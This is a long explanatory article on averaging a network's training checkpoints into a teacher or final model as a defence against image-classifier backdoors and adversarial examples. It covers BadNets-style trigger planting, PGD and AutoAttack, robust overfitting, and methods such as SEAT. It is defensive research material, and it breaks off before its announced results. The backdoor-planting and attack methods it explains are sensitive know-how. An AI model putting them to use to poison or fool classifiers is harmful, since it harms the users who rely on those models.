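# Averaging a model's own training checkpoints into a teacher, as a defence against backdoors and adversarial examples

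## Backdoors, adversarial examples and the averaged teacher

Weight averaging maintains a second network of the same shape as the neural network being trained, with weights that are a running average of those the first network has passed through. Practitioners either keep the averaged network as the finished model or compare its predictions with those of the first network during training and penalise the difference. In the second use, the averaged network is called the teacher, and the network that gradient descent updates is called the student. Both uses began in work on ordinary accuracy and on learning from few labels. Later work on security has mostly concerned adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (Niu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method that also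 uses a teacher against backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a network.

The experiments use image classifiers. A classifier uses its weights, often tens of millions of numbers, to compute a score for each class from an image's pixel values, and it outputs the class with the highest score. During training, the classifier processes labelled images in small batches. A loss function measures how far its outputs are from the labels, and after each batch an update changes all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. An epoch is one pass through the training data, and a checkpoint is a copy of the weights at one moment.

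### Planting a backdoor

The standard demonstration of a backdoor uses handwritten digits. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) copied a share of the training images and brightened one pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, where the originals are always dark. They gave the copies a wrong label of their choice and trained a network on the originals and copies together. The bright pixel is the trigger, and the wrong label is the target label. When they used 5 as the target label for images of 1, the network still classified an ordinary 1 correctly but classified a 1 with the bright pixel as a 5. Gu and colleagues repeated this for all 90 pairs of digits. Error on ordinary images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for a network trained without the altered copies, and the attack failed on at most 0.09% of images with the trigger.

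A network with a backdoor is called an infected model. It assigns a clean image x its correct label y, so f(x) = y, but assigns the same image with the trigger a target label l, so f(Trigger(x)) = l. The target is the same for every class in an all-to-one attack and depends on the true class in an all-to-all attack, for instance l = y + 1.

A model with a backdoor can pass a check on clean test images, so its user has little chance of noticing. In a second experiment, Gu and colleagues planted backdoors in a detector of US road signs. One of the triggers was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. The network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a version without the backdoor. The backdoor also survived partial retraining. Some neurons in the last convolutional layer fired only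 when a trigger was present, and they still did so after the researchers retrained the later layers for Swedish signs. Accuracy on Swedish signs was 74.9% without the trigger and 61.6% with it. Because a backdoor is stored in the weights, a defence that averages weights has to account for what those weights already contain.

### Finding an adversarial example

An adversarial example needs no tampering with the training. The attacker takes a finished network, which may be entirely honest, and an image that it classifies correctly, and looks for a nearby image that it gets wrong. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the usual definition: z is an adversarial example for the image x if z is a valid image, its distance from x is at most ε, and the network's highest score for z belongs to a class other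 than the correct one. To find z, the attacker solves a maximisation problem:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here L is the loss, so the attacker looks for the change that makes the loss for the correct answer as large as possible. The limit ε on the size of the change depends on how size is measured. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change.

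The most popular way of solving the problem approximately is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the basis of both attack and defence. For the ℓ∞ limit it repeats one step:

x ← Π( x + s · sign(∇ₓL) )

For each pixel value, the gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which a small change raises the loss. The step moves every value by the same amount s in that direction, and the projection Π brings any value beyond the limit back within it.

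Take a picture of a cat from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32 colour images in ten classes. It consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. The customary limit is 8/255, and Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, take ten steps of 2/255 when they generate examples for training. Suppose that one red value is 120 and that the gradient keeps pointing upwards. The value goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128, and there it stays, because the projection cuts the next step back. All 3,072 values move in this way at once, none by more than eight levels. A person still sees the cat, and the network may answer "dog". (PGD usually starts from a random point inside the limit, so the real path is less tidy.)

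A backdoor attacker acts during training and afterwards only has to show the network a trigger, which is often the same for every image. An adversarial attacker acts after training and usually computes a new change for each image. Gu and colleagues call adversarial inputs "bugs in non-malicious models", whereas a backdoor is deliberate. Niu and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly treated the two attacks as separate problems with separate defences.

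### The three measures

Clean accuracy (ACC) is the share of unmodified test images that a network classifies correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images that the network assigns to the target label. The goal of a backdoor defence is to lower ASR without losing much ACC. Gu and colleagues instead report error measured against the attacker's labels, so their worst case of 0.09% error corresponds to an ASR of 99.91%.

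Robust accuracy (RACC) is the share of adversarial examples that the network classifies correctly. It is harder to measure reliably than ACC, which needs only a test set, because it depends on an attack that searches for adversarial examples and can miss ones that exist. A measured RACC is therefore an upper limit on the network's accuracy against the best possible attacker. In one extreme case that Gowal and colleagues report, a large network with the same weights scored 71.08% under PGD with 20 steps and 60.63% under a stronger suite of attacks.

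Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual images, found that the final losses were close together, and conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. The conjecture held up less well on other people's defences. Croce and Hein attribute this partly to PGD's fixed step size and partly to its loss. If a network is extremely confident in the correct class, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss rounds to zero in computer arithmetic, and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the network's scores by a large constant is enough to cause this without changing any of its decisions.

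Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks that need no tuning by the user: two versions of PGD that adapt their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that ignores the scale of the scores; FAB, another gradient-based method; and Square Attack, which queries the network without using gradients. In tests on over 50 classifiers from 35 papers, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10%. AutoAttack has since become the standard test. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes RobustBench, a public leaderboard that lists the accuracy of more than 120 defences under AutoAttack.

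The size limit matters as much as the attack. With a limit of zero, RACC would equal ACC, and a large enough limit would let the attacker replace the cat with a picture of a dog. Readers can interpret a figure such as "56% robust" only if they know the attack, the norm and the limit.

### Adversarial training and robust overfitting

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training. Mądry and colleagues write it as a min-max problem:

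minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where θ stands for the weights and the average runs over the training data. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem from above. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on its results. In practice the training loop takes a batch, runs PGD against the current weights, and then makes one update on the altered images with their correct labels. "Correct" here means the label in the data, including any that an attacker has put there, and Niu and colleagues note that adversarial training on poisoned data does not defend against backdoors.

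Continuing adversarial training past a certain point tends to make a network less robust on test images, a problem called robust overfitting. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) documented this effect. In ordinary deep learning, test performance usually holds steady or improves with longer training. Rice and colleagues trained a network adversarially on CIFAR-10 and measured its error under ten-step PGD at 8/255. The error on test images fell to 43.2% shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate (the size of each update), then climbed to 51.4% by the end of training, although the loss on training images kept falling. RACC therefore dropped from 56.8% to 48.6%.

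Rice and colleagues found the effect on every dataset they tried, with both norms. Between the best checkpoint and the end of training, robust error rose from 39.0% to 45.6% on SVHN, a dataset of street-view house numbers, and from 71.9% to 78.6% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, at the smaller limit of 4/255, it rose from 62.7% to 85.5%, though the final figure fluctuated considerably. Smoother learning-rate schedules gave smoother curves but the same decline. TRADES, another form of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against robust accuracy, declined too, with its robust error rising from 44.1% to 50.6% in their reproduction. Rice and colleagues recommend early stopping, which means keeping the best checkpoint and discarding the rest of the run. Regularisation and data augmentation did not reliably beat it.

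Early stopping is used when a network is good for only a short stretch of training and then gets worse. Averaging the checkpoints is another way to preserve what that stretch produced, and weight averaging was first used for adversarial defence in this setting.

### Where the averaged teacher comes from

Averaging the successive weights of an optimisation run is an older idea than deep learning. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) traces it to Ruppert in 1988 and Polyak in 1990. Two papers developed the forms relevant here.

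Tarvainen and Valpola (2017), in *Mean teachers are better role models*, worked on semi-supervised learning, where only a few of the training images have labels. For the unlabelled images, they took targets from a teacher whose weights average the student's past weights. The student is trained to minimise a consistency loss, the squared difference between its own prediction and the teacher's on the same image under different random noise. Gradient descent changes only the student. After each step, the teacher's weights move a little towards the student's new weights, which improves the next targets. The danger is confirmation bias, because the targets may be wrong and a student that gives them too much weight stops learning anything new.

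Tarvainen and Valpola's experiments give a fairly clean estimate of what averaging adds. On SVHN with 250 labels, training on the labels alone gave 27.77% error. Adding a consistency loss with the current student as its own teacher reduced this to 9.69%, and using the averaged teacher instead reduced it to 4.35%. All three were evaluated with averaged weights, so the last improvement comes from using the average as a source of targets rather than as the final model. The comparison is not perfect, because the two consistency methods also differ in whether gradients flow through the teacher's side. With all 73,257 labels, both consistency methods scored 2.50%, so in that experiment the averaged teacher helped only when labels were scarce. Adversarial training normally has all its labels, so any gain there needs a different explanation.

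*Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* (Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues, 2018) introduced stochastic weight averaging. The method takes a network at or near the end of ordinary training, continues training it with a high constant or cyclical learning rate, records the weights once per epoch or cycle, and averages them equally. The average serves only as the final model and doesn't influence training, so there is no teacher. On CIFAR-100, a 164-layer network reached 79.77% accuracy with this method, against 78.49% with ordinary training of the same length. The method requires storing one more copy of the weights. It also needs a pass over the data at the end to recompute the batch-normalisation statistics, because the averaged network never processed any data during training.

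Using an averaged model as the teacher and using it as the final model are separate decisions, though they are often combined. Tarvainen and Valpola, for example, also use the teacher for the final predictions. Gowal and colleagues brought the averaged final model into adversarial training, with an average that never affects the updates. Zhang, Gao and colleagues brought in the averaged teacher in *Alleviating Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training With Consistency Regularization*. If a paper does both and reports only one number, readers can't tell which of them helped.

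Averaging weights also differs from averaging predictions. Temporal Ensembling, the method that Mean Teacher was designed to improve, stores a running average of the network's past predictions for every training image. Each average changes only once per epoch, so the targets update slowly on a large dataset. A weight-averaged teacher changes after every training step and can produce a target for a new image.

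For checkpoints that lie close together the two kinds of average nearly coincide. Izmailov and colleagues show why. Write each checkpoint as wᵢ = w̄ + Δᵢ, where w̄ is the average of the weights, and expand its prediction around w̄:

f(wᵢ) = f(w̄) + ∇f(w̄) · Δᵢ + terms of order Δ²

The deviations Δᵢ sum to zero by construction, so the middle term vanishes when the predictions are averaged. The averaged network's predictions therefore differ from the average of the checkpoints' predictions only by terms of order Δ², while the predictions of two individual checkpoints differ by terms of order Δ. In the paper's test, consecutive checkpoints gave the same label to at most 87.33% of images, and the averaged network agreed with the ensemble of checkpoints on 95.26%. The argument applies only to checkpoints that are close together. If they are far apart, as an infected model and a thoroughly repaired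 one may be, there is no guarantee that the network halfway between them behaves like a blend of the two.

### How long the starting weights last

Most of the later methods use an exponential moving average (EMA). After every update of the student, the teacher changes by

teacher ← α · teacher + (1 − α) · student

The decay α lies between 0 and 1, usually close to 1. Applying the rule n times, from a teacher that starts at teacher₀, gives

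teacherₙ = αⁿ · teacher₀ + (1 − α) · [ studentₙ + α · studentₙ₋₁ + α² · studentₙ₋₂ + … + αⁿ⁻¹ · student₁ ]

The student of k updates ago thus has the share (1 − α)αᵏ. With α = 0.999 the newest student contributes 0.1%, and the one from 1,000 updates earlier about 0.037%. The starting weights keep the share αⁿ, which can be very large:

| Decay α | after 10 updates | after 100 | after 1,000 | after 4,600 |
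|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 | practically 0 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.01 |

Whether the starting weights' share of the teacher matters depends on the length of the run. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so batches of 128 give about 390 updates per epoch. At α = 0.999, the starting weights' share falls to 1% after about twelve epochs, and a full adversarial training run lasts 200. A defender repairing an infected model starts from the infected weights and typically has a small extra dataset. With 1,000 images in batches of 100, one pass makes ten updates, and at α = 0.99 the infected weights still make up 90% of the teacher.

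A teacher with 37% infected weights need not have an ASR of 37%, because behaviour does not necessarily change in proportion to the weights. The formula does limit how far the teacher can have moved. If teacher and student start from the same weights, the teacher's displacement from the start is a weighted sum of the student's displacements, with coefficients that add up to 1 − αⁿ. Even if the student jumped to perfectly clean weights at the first update and stayed there, the teacher would have moved less than a tenth of the way to them after ten updates with α = 0.99.

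A warm-up removes the dependence on the starting copy. The arithmetic comes from the equal average. Izmailov and colleagues update theirs by

average ← (n · average + new weights) / (n + 1)

which is the EMA rule with a decay of n/(n + 1), growing as 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. They count the starting network as one member of the average, so after ten updates it has a share of 1/11, or 9%, where a fixed decay of 0.99 would have left it 90%. A warm-up schedule uses the smaller of n/(n + 1) and the intended α, and can begin at n = 0. The first decay is then zero, the teacher becomes a copy of the first updated student, and the starting copy is gone. From there the teacher is an equal average of all students so far, until n/(n + 1) reaches α (at n = 99 for 0.99, at n = 999 for 0.999) and the ordinary rule takes over.

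Tarvainen and Valpola used a cruder version on SVHN, with α = 0.99 for the first 40,000 updates and 0.999 afterwards. They reasoned that the student improves quickly at first, so its old weights should fade from the average quickly, and that a longer average helps once progress slows. If the students' weights are still close to the infected ones, their average will be too, whichever warm-up is used.

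### The flat-minimum explanation

The usual explanation for why an average of checkpoints should be better than the last one is that good solutions lie in a wide, flat-bottomed basin of the training loss, plotted over all possible weights. Gradient descent with noisy batches wanders around the edge of this basin and stops near the rim. The average of many points near the rim lies further in. The loss on test images has a similar shape but is shifted slightly to one side, so a point near the rim may fall on a steep slope of the test loss, while a central point still lies on the flat.

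Izmailov and colleagues found evidence for this picture. When they moved away from each solution along ten random directions, the loss rose more slowly around the averaged solution than around the ordinary one. On the straight line between the two, the ordinary solution was close to a steep rise in loss. It also had a slightly lower training loss than the averaged solution but a worse test result. In adversarial training, Zhang and colleagues found that the loss was flatter around the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy than around the last one.

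This explanation is not a proof. The classical theorem on averaging, by Polyak and Juditsky, assumes a convex loss, which neural networks do not have. Izmailov and colleagues themselves cite an objection by Dinh and others that every known definition of sharpness is unsatisfactory and cannot explain generalisation on its own. They also cite a method that seeks wide valleys and finds them, but generalises only about as well as ordinary training.

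A simpler possible explanation is that averaging cancels noise, and *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* suggests that it might act as a proxy for lowering the learning rate. One of Izmailov and colleagues' experiments fits that explanation fairly well. They trained a network on CIFAR-100 at a constant learning rate, which kept the individual checkpoints at about 65% accuracy, but the average of those checkpoints reached 81.7%. Ordinary training of the same architecture with a falling learning rate reached 80.8% in fewer epochs, so most of the gain was available without averaging. They also found that an exponential average over a run with a falling learning rate did about as well as the run itself. Their case for flatness therefore rests on equal-weight averages at high learning rates, and it applies to the EMA teachers in later papers only by analogy.

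Flatness explains even less about backdoors. It describes the loss on the available data, and a backdoored model classifies clean images as well as a model without a backdoor. The model can therefore be in the middle of a wide, flat region of low loss on clean images and still have its backdoor.

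## Keeping the average as the final model in adversarial training

In the autumn of 2020 two groups reported, within weeks of each other, that averaging a network's weights during adversarial training makes it more robust. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, combined averaging with a second technique, while Gowal and colleagues tested it on its own. Both groups used the average only as the final model. Averaging soon became routine. *Improving Robust Generalization by Direct PAC-Bayesian Bound Minimization* (2022) lists it among the popular methods for making robustness carry over to test data, with a decay that is "commonly set to 0.995". The early experiments are still useful because they compare the same training with and without the average.

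### The gain for each decay

Gowal and colleagues trained a residual network with 28 layers and 36 million weights on CIFAR-10, with adversarial perturbations limited to 8/255. Each run lasted 200 epochs, or 78,000 updates with batches of 128 images. The learning rate fell tenfold halfway through and again at three quarters. They tested exponential moving averages with nine decays.

They trained two networks for each setting and saved each one's best checkpoint, judged by PGD with 40 steps (PGD-40) on 1,024 validation images. They then tested the better of the two on the full test set with a much stronger set of attacks, which combined AutoAttack's adaptive PGD attacks with the MultiTargeted attack. Saving the best checkpoint is a form of early stopping, and they did this both with and without averaging, so any gain from averaging is in addition to the gain from early stopping.

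They repeated the experiment with 500,000 extra web images labelled by an ordinary classifier. These runs took 19,500 updates, with batches of 1,024 images, half of which were extra images. In the table below, "memory" is 1/(1 − α), the number of updates after which the old weights' share of the average has fallen to about 37%.

| Decay α | Memory in updates | RACC, CIFAR-10 only | RACC, with extra images |
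|---|---|---|---|
| no averaging | – | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 50.46% | 58.12% |
| 0.9625 | 27 | 50.53% | 58.23% |
| 0.975 | 40 | 50.65% | 58.37% |
| 0.9875 | 80 | 51.45% | 58.33% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 51.37% | 58.69% |
| 0.9925 | 133 | 51.44% | 58.74% |
| 0.995 | 200 | 52.10% | 59.14% |
| 0.9975 | 400 | 52.31% | 58.19% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 52.21% | 57.16% |

Short averages did not help. On CIFAR-10 alone, robust accuracy began to improve when the average had a memory of about 80 updates. The gain peaked at 1.51 points over the baseline with a memory of 400 updates, or roughly one epoch. Gowal and colleagues quote a gain of 1.41 points, which matches their figure for a decay of 0.999. With the extra images, a decay of 0.995 worked best and gained 0.73 points, while a decay of 0.999 lowered robust accuracy by 1.25 points compared with no averaging. Clean accuracy showed no clear trend. It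 was between 83.4% and 86.3% for the averaged networks and 84.85% for the baseline, which varied by 1.2 points between runs.

The comparison probably favours averaging by about a tenth of a point, because each averaged figure comes from the better of two runs, while the baseline figures are means over ten runs, with a spread of about a quarter of a point. The gain on CIFAR-10 alone is much larger than this, and it holds for all three of the longest averages. The 0.73-point gain with extra images is less certain, because it is the best result from nine decay values and the neighbouring values gave +0.33 and −0.22.

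A decay value is also hard to interpret without the batch size and the length of the run. At 0.999, the average covers about the last 1.3% of a run of 78,000 updates but over 5% of a run of 19,500, which may be why the same value helped in one setting and hurt in the other. For their final models, Gowal and colleagues set the decay at 0.995 per 1,024 images and adjusted it for batch size, using its square root, about 0.9975, for batches of 512.

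Without averaging, the most robust checkpoint comes shortly after the second cut in the learning rate, and a defender who checks too rarely can miss it. The averaged network held its higher robust accuracy for about 25 epochs. It also reached about 50% robust accuracy against PGD-40 early in training, so Gowal and colleagues suggested combining averaging with forms of adversarial training that need less compute. PGD-40 is a weaker attack than the one in the final test, so this 50% isn't comparable with the 50.80% in the table.

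For comparison, replacing ordinary adversarial training with TRADES gained 1.11 points in the same setup. Gowal and colleagues then combined TRADES, averaging, a smoother activation function and a network with 267 million weights. This combination scored 57.20% under AutoAttack without extra data and 65.88% with it, while the best earlier models scored 53.74% and 59.53%. Averaging accounts for an unknown part of these improvements, because the other components changed at the same time.

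### One run instead of several networks

A more familiar way to get a steadier classifier is to train several networks separately and average their predictions. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training with Stochastic Weight Average*, give two reasons against doing this in adversarial training. The obvious one is the extra computation, since every network needs its own PGD attack at every update.

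Their other reason is a problem they call the dilemma of decoupling. Adversarial training works best when the training examples are the worst ones for the model the attacker will face. With an ensemble, the defender has to choose between generating examples against each member and generating them against the whole ensemble. If each member trains on examples that fool that member, those examples are not the worst ones for the ensemble. If all members train on examples that fool the ensemble, each trains on weaker attacks against itself, and sharing the same examples makes the members more alike. The ensemble then behaves like a single large network and loses much of the benefit of having different members.

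Averaging the weights along one training run mostly avoids the choice. Successive weights are close together, so their average behaves much like an ensemble, and an adversarial example that is nearly the worst case for the current weights is nearly the worst case for the average too.

To keep them close, Hwang and colleagues, unlike Gowal and colleagues, replaced the network's weights at the end of every epoch with the average over the last four epochs (1,564 sets of weights on CIFAR-10) and continued training from there. The average therefore affects training, but it provides no targets and no consistency loss. They began the replacements after 100 epochs of ordinary adversarial training, continued for another 100, and raised the learning rate fourfold. They had to recompute the batch-normalisation statistics after each replacement, and were surprised to find that clean images worked about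 as well for this as adversarial ones.

On CIFAR-10, the robust accuracy of an 18-layer network under ten-step PGD rose from 53.01% to 58.56%, and that of a larger network rose from 56.44% to 60.94%. On CIFAR-100, the 18-layer network improved from 25.95% to 28.61%. These figures are for the best checkpoint of each run.

Much of the 5.55-point gain on CIFAR-10 came from the way Hwang and colleagues sampled the training images. They redrew the images each epoch and gave those that the averaged network had misclassified three times the usual chance of selection. Their comparison of sampling methods has a baseline of 56.08%, which appears to be the method without redrawing. If so, redrawing contributed 2.48 points, and averaging, together with its higher learning rate, contributed about 3.07.

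Even 3.07 points is about twice the gain Gowal and colleagues found, but the tests differ. Hwang and colleagues used PGD and an older optimisation-based attack, not AutoAttack. They did check whether PGD was failing because it had lost its gradient. Running 1,000 steps lowered the 58.56% only to 58.13%, and with no limit on perturbation size the attack succeeded on every image. These checks make a gross error unlikely, but they don't measure how well the gain would hold up under attacks with a different loss.

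### Averaging combined with distillation

Chen and colleagues added weight averaging to adversarial training to smooth the weights, and distillation to smooth the outputs. Distillation trains a network, the student, to match the predictions of another, the teacher. This smooths the outputs because the teacher gives some probability to the wrong classes, while a label gives them none. According to AI-SCHOLAR's *A Smoothing Method For Robust Overfitting Suppression*, a summary of the paper, the loss is a weighted sum of the usual adversarial training loss and two distillation terms, one with an adversarially trained teacher and one with a normally trained teacher. Both teachers are trained beforehand and stay fixed while the student trains, and neither is an average of the student's weights.

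Chen and colleagues report that combining averaging with distillation raised clean accuracy by 3.72 to 6.68 points and robust accuracy by 0.22 to 2.03 points across five datasets, two norms and three forms of adversarial training. In experiments by Gowal and colleagues, averaging alone left clean accuracy about the same, so the clean gain here probably owes more to distillation, particularly from the normally trained teacher. The robust gain is similar in size to the gain from averaging alone in those experiments, so averaging could account for it. This is only a rough inference because the networks and baselines differed.

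Averaging and distillation may also be partly interchangeable as remedies for robust overfitting. According to *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021), Chen and colleagues distilled from an adversarially trained teacher and found that they also needed both averaging and a normally trained teacher to curb robust overfitting. The paper reports that distillation from the adversarially trained teacher can curb it alone if the distillation parameters are well tuned.

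Chen and colleagues started their average at the first cut in the learning rate, when robust overfitting sets in. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* warns that the benefit may depend strongly on the starting epoch and the decay.

### The averaged model overfits as well

Once robust overfitting begins, each update adds slightly worse weights to the average, and the earlier, better weights count for less. In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) plotted robust accuracy through training and found that, after the learning rate dropped, the averaged network had higher robust accuracy than the student but also declined as training continued. Averaging delays and reduces robust overfitting, but a defender who uses it still has to stop training early.

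They therefore hypothesized that averaging would help more if the student's robust accuracy could be held steady, because the average would then combine many good sets of weights instead of a few good ones and many that had deteriorated. In the one case they had, training with the 500,000 extra images eliminated robust overfitting, and averaging still raised robust accuracy further.

To get the same effect without outside data, Rebuffi and colleagues used data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images. The standard scheme for CIFAR-10, pad and crop, adds a four-pixel border and cuts out a random 32×32 window. MixUp blends two images, Cutout blanks out a square, and CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another. They confirmed the earlier finding that, without averaging, augmentation beyond pad and crop does not raise a network's best robust accuracy. But MixUp and CutMix did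 stop robust accuracy from declining after its peak, and with averaging, it kept rising until the end of training under both schemes.

They measured the effect with TRADES, a 28-layer network, 400 epochs and a decay of 0.999, again keeping the best checkpoint in every case and using the same strong mixture of attacks as Gowal and colleagues:

| Augmentation | RACC without averaging | RACC with averaging | Gain in points |
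|---|---|---|---|
| none | 42.27% | 49.74% | 7.47 |
| pad and crop | 53.66% | 54.44% | 0.78 |
| CutMix | about 52.5% | 57.50% | about 5 |

The 52.5% for CutMix follows from another of their results. Averaging the predictions of two separately trained CutMix networks gave 56.35%, which they report as 3.82 points better than one such network. A single run with averaged weights scored higher than these two networks combined.

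The last two rows fit the hypothesis well. CutMix is slightly worse than pad and crop without averaging, but three points better with it. The row without augmentation fits less well. Augmentation generally restrains overfitting, so a network trained without it should overfit badly and gain little from averaging, yet its gain is the largest of the three. Gowal and colleagues' results also fit less well, since averaging helped less with the extra images, where overfitting is absent, than without them. Averaging may also help in a way the hypothesis doesn't cover. Besides combining many good checkpoints, as with CutMix, it may rescue a run whose good stretch is too short or too erratic for early stopping to catch.

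Rebuffi and colleagues took three checkpoints with nearly the same robust accuracy from one CutMix run and compared their predictions image by image. Of the 10,000 test images, each checkpoint misclassified an average of 888 that the other two got right. Checkpoints with similar robust accuracy can therefore make different mistakes, some of which averaging could correct.

The best decay depends on the same condition. With CutMix, a higher decay always gave a more robust network. With pad and crop, the best decay was 0.9925, and higher values included too many deteriorated weights in the average. At the batch size of 512, a decay of 0.9925 gives the average a memory of about 1.4 epochs, close to the one epoch that Gowal and colleagues found best on CIFAR-10 alone. A decay of 0.999 was therefore too high for pad and crop, so the gain of 0.78 points in the table probably understates the benefit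 of averaging there.

Just after the learning rate drops, the student's weights move quickly to a different region, and for a while the average mixes old and new weights that lie far apart. Rebuffi and colleagues saw the averaged network's accuracy dip at this point before it recovered.

### Averaging in later record scores

Rebuffi and colleagues' 267-million-weight network, trained with CutMix and averaging, reached 60.07% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack without outside data, compared with 57.20% for Gowal and colleagues. With the 500,000 extra images, the large network reached 66.56%. With those images, CutMix added only 0.68 points to the large network's score and lowered the smaller network's by about one point. Rebuffi and colleagues attributed the drop to the smaller network being too small to use so much data.

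Scores have risen considerably since then, and a 2024 model by Bartoldson and colleagues is listed at 73.71% under AutoAttack. The comparisons from 2020 and 2021 give no reliable estimate of how much averaging contributes at that level, because its measured effect ranged from a loss of 1.25 points to a gain of 7.47, depending on the decay, the augmentation and the amount of data. A leaderboard does not show the contribution either, since it lists one score for each finished model. Measuring it would require testing the student's own best checkpoint from the same run under the same attacks.

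## Self-ensemble adversarial training and the median alternative

The experiments of 2020 and 2021 measured what weight averaging adds to adversarial training but came with little theory. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Self-Ensemble Adversarial Training for Improved Robustness*, compared the averaged network mathematically with an ensemble of its past versions and investigated why averaging stops helping late in training. Niu and colleagues later named this method, SEAT, as one of two that inspired their backdoor defence. Hu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *MEAT*, argued that SEAT gives the most influence to the worst checkpoints, and replaced its average with a median.

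### How SEAT works

SEAT starts with a network, the student, and an identical copy that will hold the average. For each batch, SEAT first makes an ordinary adversarial training update of the student, with ten PGD steps from a random starting point and the cross-entropy loss. It then moves the average towards the student's new weights, using a decay that grows during a warm-up:

α′ = min( α, t/(t + c) )

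average ← α′ · average + (1 − α′) · student

Here t is the number of updates so far and c is a constant. Setting c = 1 gives the equal-average warm-up, and c = 0 gives no warm-up. When training ends, the defender keeps the average and discards the student.

The PGD attack targets only the student, and the average supplies no training targets, so SEAT has no teacher. It also adds very little training time. On one graphics card, training took 273 minutes instead of 272 for an 18-layer network, and 1,544 instead of 1,534 for a larger one. Updating the average once per epoch instead of after every batch gave nearly the same peak robustness, though robustness fell somewhat faster after the peak.

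Some later methods feed the average back into training. In *Generalist++*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) train two or three networks on separate tasks, such as clean images and adversarial examples under one norm. They keep an exponential average of the networks' combined weights, with a decay of 0.999, and periodically copy it into all of them. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) concerns adversarial training with single-step attacks, in which robustness can suddenly collapse. Its method keeps an average in the robust region of weight space so that training can return there after a collapse.

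### Averaged weights and averaged predictions

An ensemble of past models would run every model on an image and average the predictions. SEAT runs one network with averaged weights. To compare them, write θₜ for the student's weights after update t, θ̃ for the averaged weights, and βₜ for the share of model t in the ensemble, with all shares adding up to 1. Expanding each prediction around θ̃ gives

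Σ βₜ f(θₜ) − f(θ̃) = ∇f(θ̃) · Σ βₜ(θₜ − θ̃) + terms of order Δ²

where Δ is the distance from the average to the farthest past model. Izmailov and colleagues had made this argument for equal shares, where the first term on the right vanishes. Wang and Wang extend it to the unequal shares of an exponential average. The first term vanishes if the ensemble gives each model the same share that it has in the averaged weights. They state that it vanishes only then, which is not strictly true. If three past models had a single weight each, with values 1, 2 and 3, the equal average would be 2, and so would the middle model alone. Such coincidences are unlikely with millions of weights.

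A network with a single weight w shows how the gap behaves. Suppose that it assigns the correct class the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), and take two past versions of it:

| Two weights | Shares in the ensemble | Shares in the averaged weight | Average of predictions | Prediction of averaged weight | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 1.2 | 50/50 | 50/50 | 74.98% | 75.03% | 0.05 |
| 1.0 and 1.2 | 50/50 | 90/10 | 74.98% | 73.50% | 1.48 |
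| 1.0 and 1.2 | 90/10 | 90/10 | 73.48% | 73.50% | 0.02 |
| 1.0 and 5.0 | 50/50 | 50/50 | 86.22% | 95.26% | 9.04 |

The two averages almost coincide when their shares match and the models' weights are close, although the two models' own predictions differ by 3.75 points. The averages differ more when the shares differ. They also differ more when the weights are far apart, even if the shares match, because the terms of order Δ² are then no longer small.

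The theorem doesn't limit how far apart the past models may be, so whether they are close enough has to be tested by experiment. In a test by Izmailov and colleagues, the class probabilities of consecutive checkpoints differed by 0.126 on average, and those of the averaged network and the ensemble differed by 0.079, which is smaller but not negligible. *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) reports that averaged weights performed slightly better than averaged predictions when the models came from separate runs with the same starting weights and similar settings. When the starting weights differed, the ensemble of predictions improved and the weight average got worse. Successive students in one run share their starting weights, which favours SEAT, but a student's weights may change a lot between the first epoch and the last. The exponential average reduces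 this problem by giving the early students almost no share of the average.

Izmailov and colleagues regard this closeness to an ensemble as an advantage, since a single network can then replace the ensemble. Wang and Wang conclude nearly the opposite, because late in training the past models make almost the same predictions, so averaging them gains little. They call this homogenisation, and argue that SEAT does better because its predictions remain different from those of an ensemble of past models.

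This part of the argument is weak. When the two models in the toy example are close together, the two averages differ noticeably only if they weight the models differently, and SEAT gives more weight to the late, similar models. A difference also isn't necessarily an improvement. Wang and Wang address this experimentally by plotting the test loss around the best single network and around SEAT's average, and the loss changes more slowly around the average.

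### Results against adversarial training and TRADES

Wang and Wang tested SEAT mainly on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255. They used an 18-layer residual network (ResNet-18) and a 32-layer wide residual network (WRN-32-10). The figures below are means of five runs.

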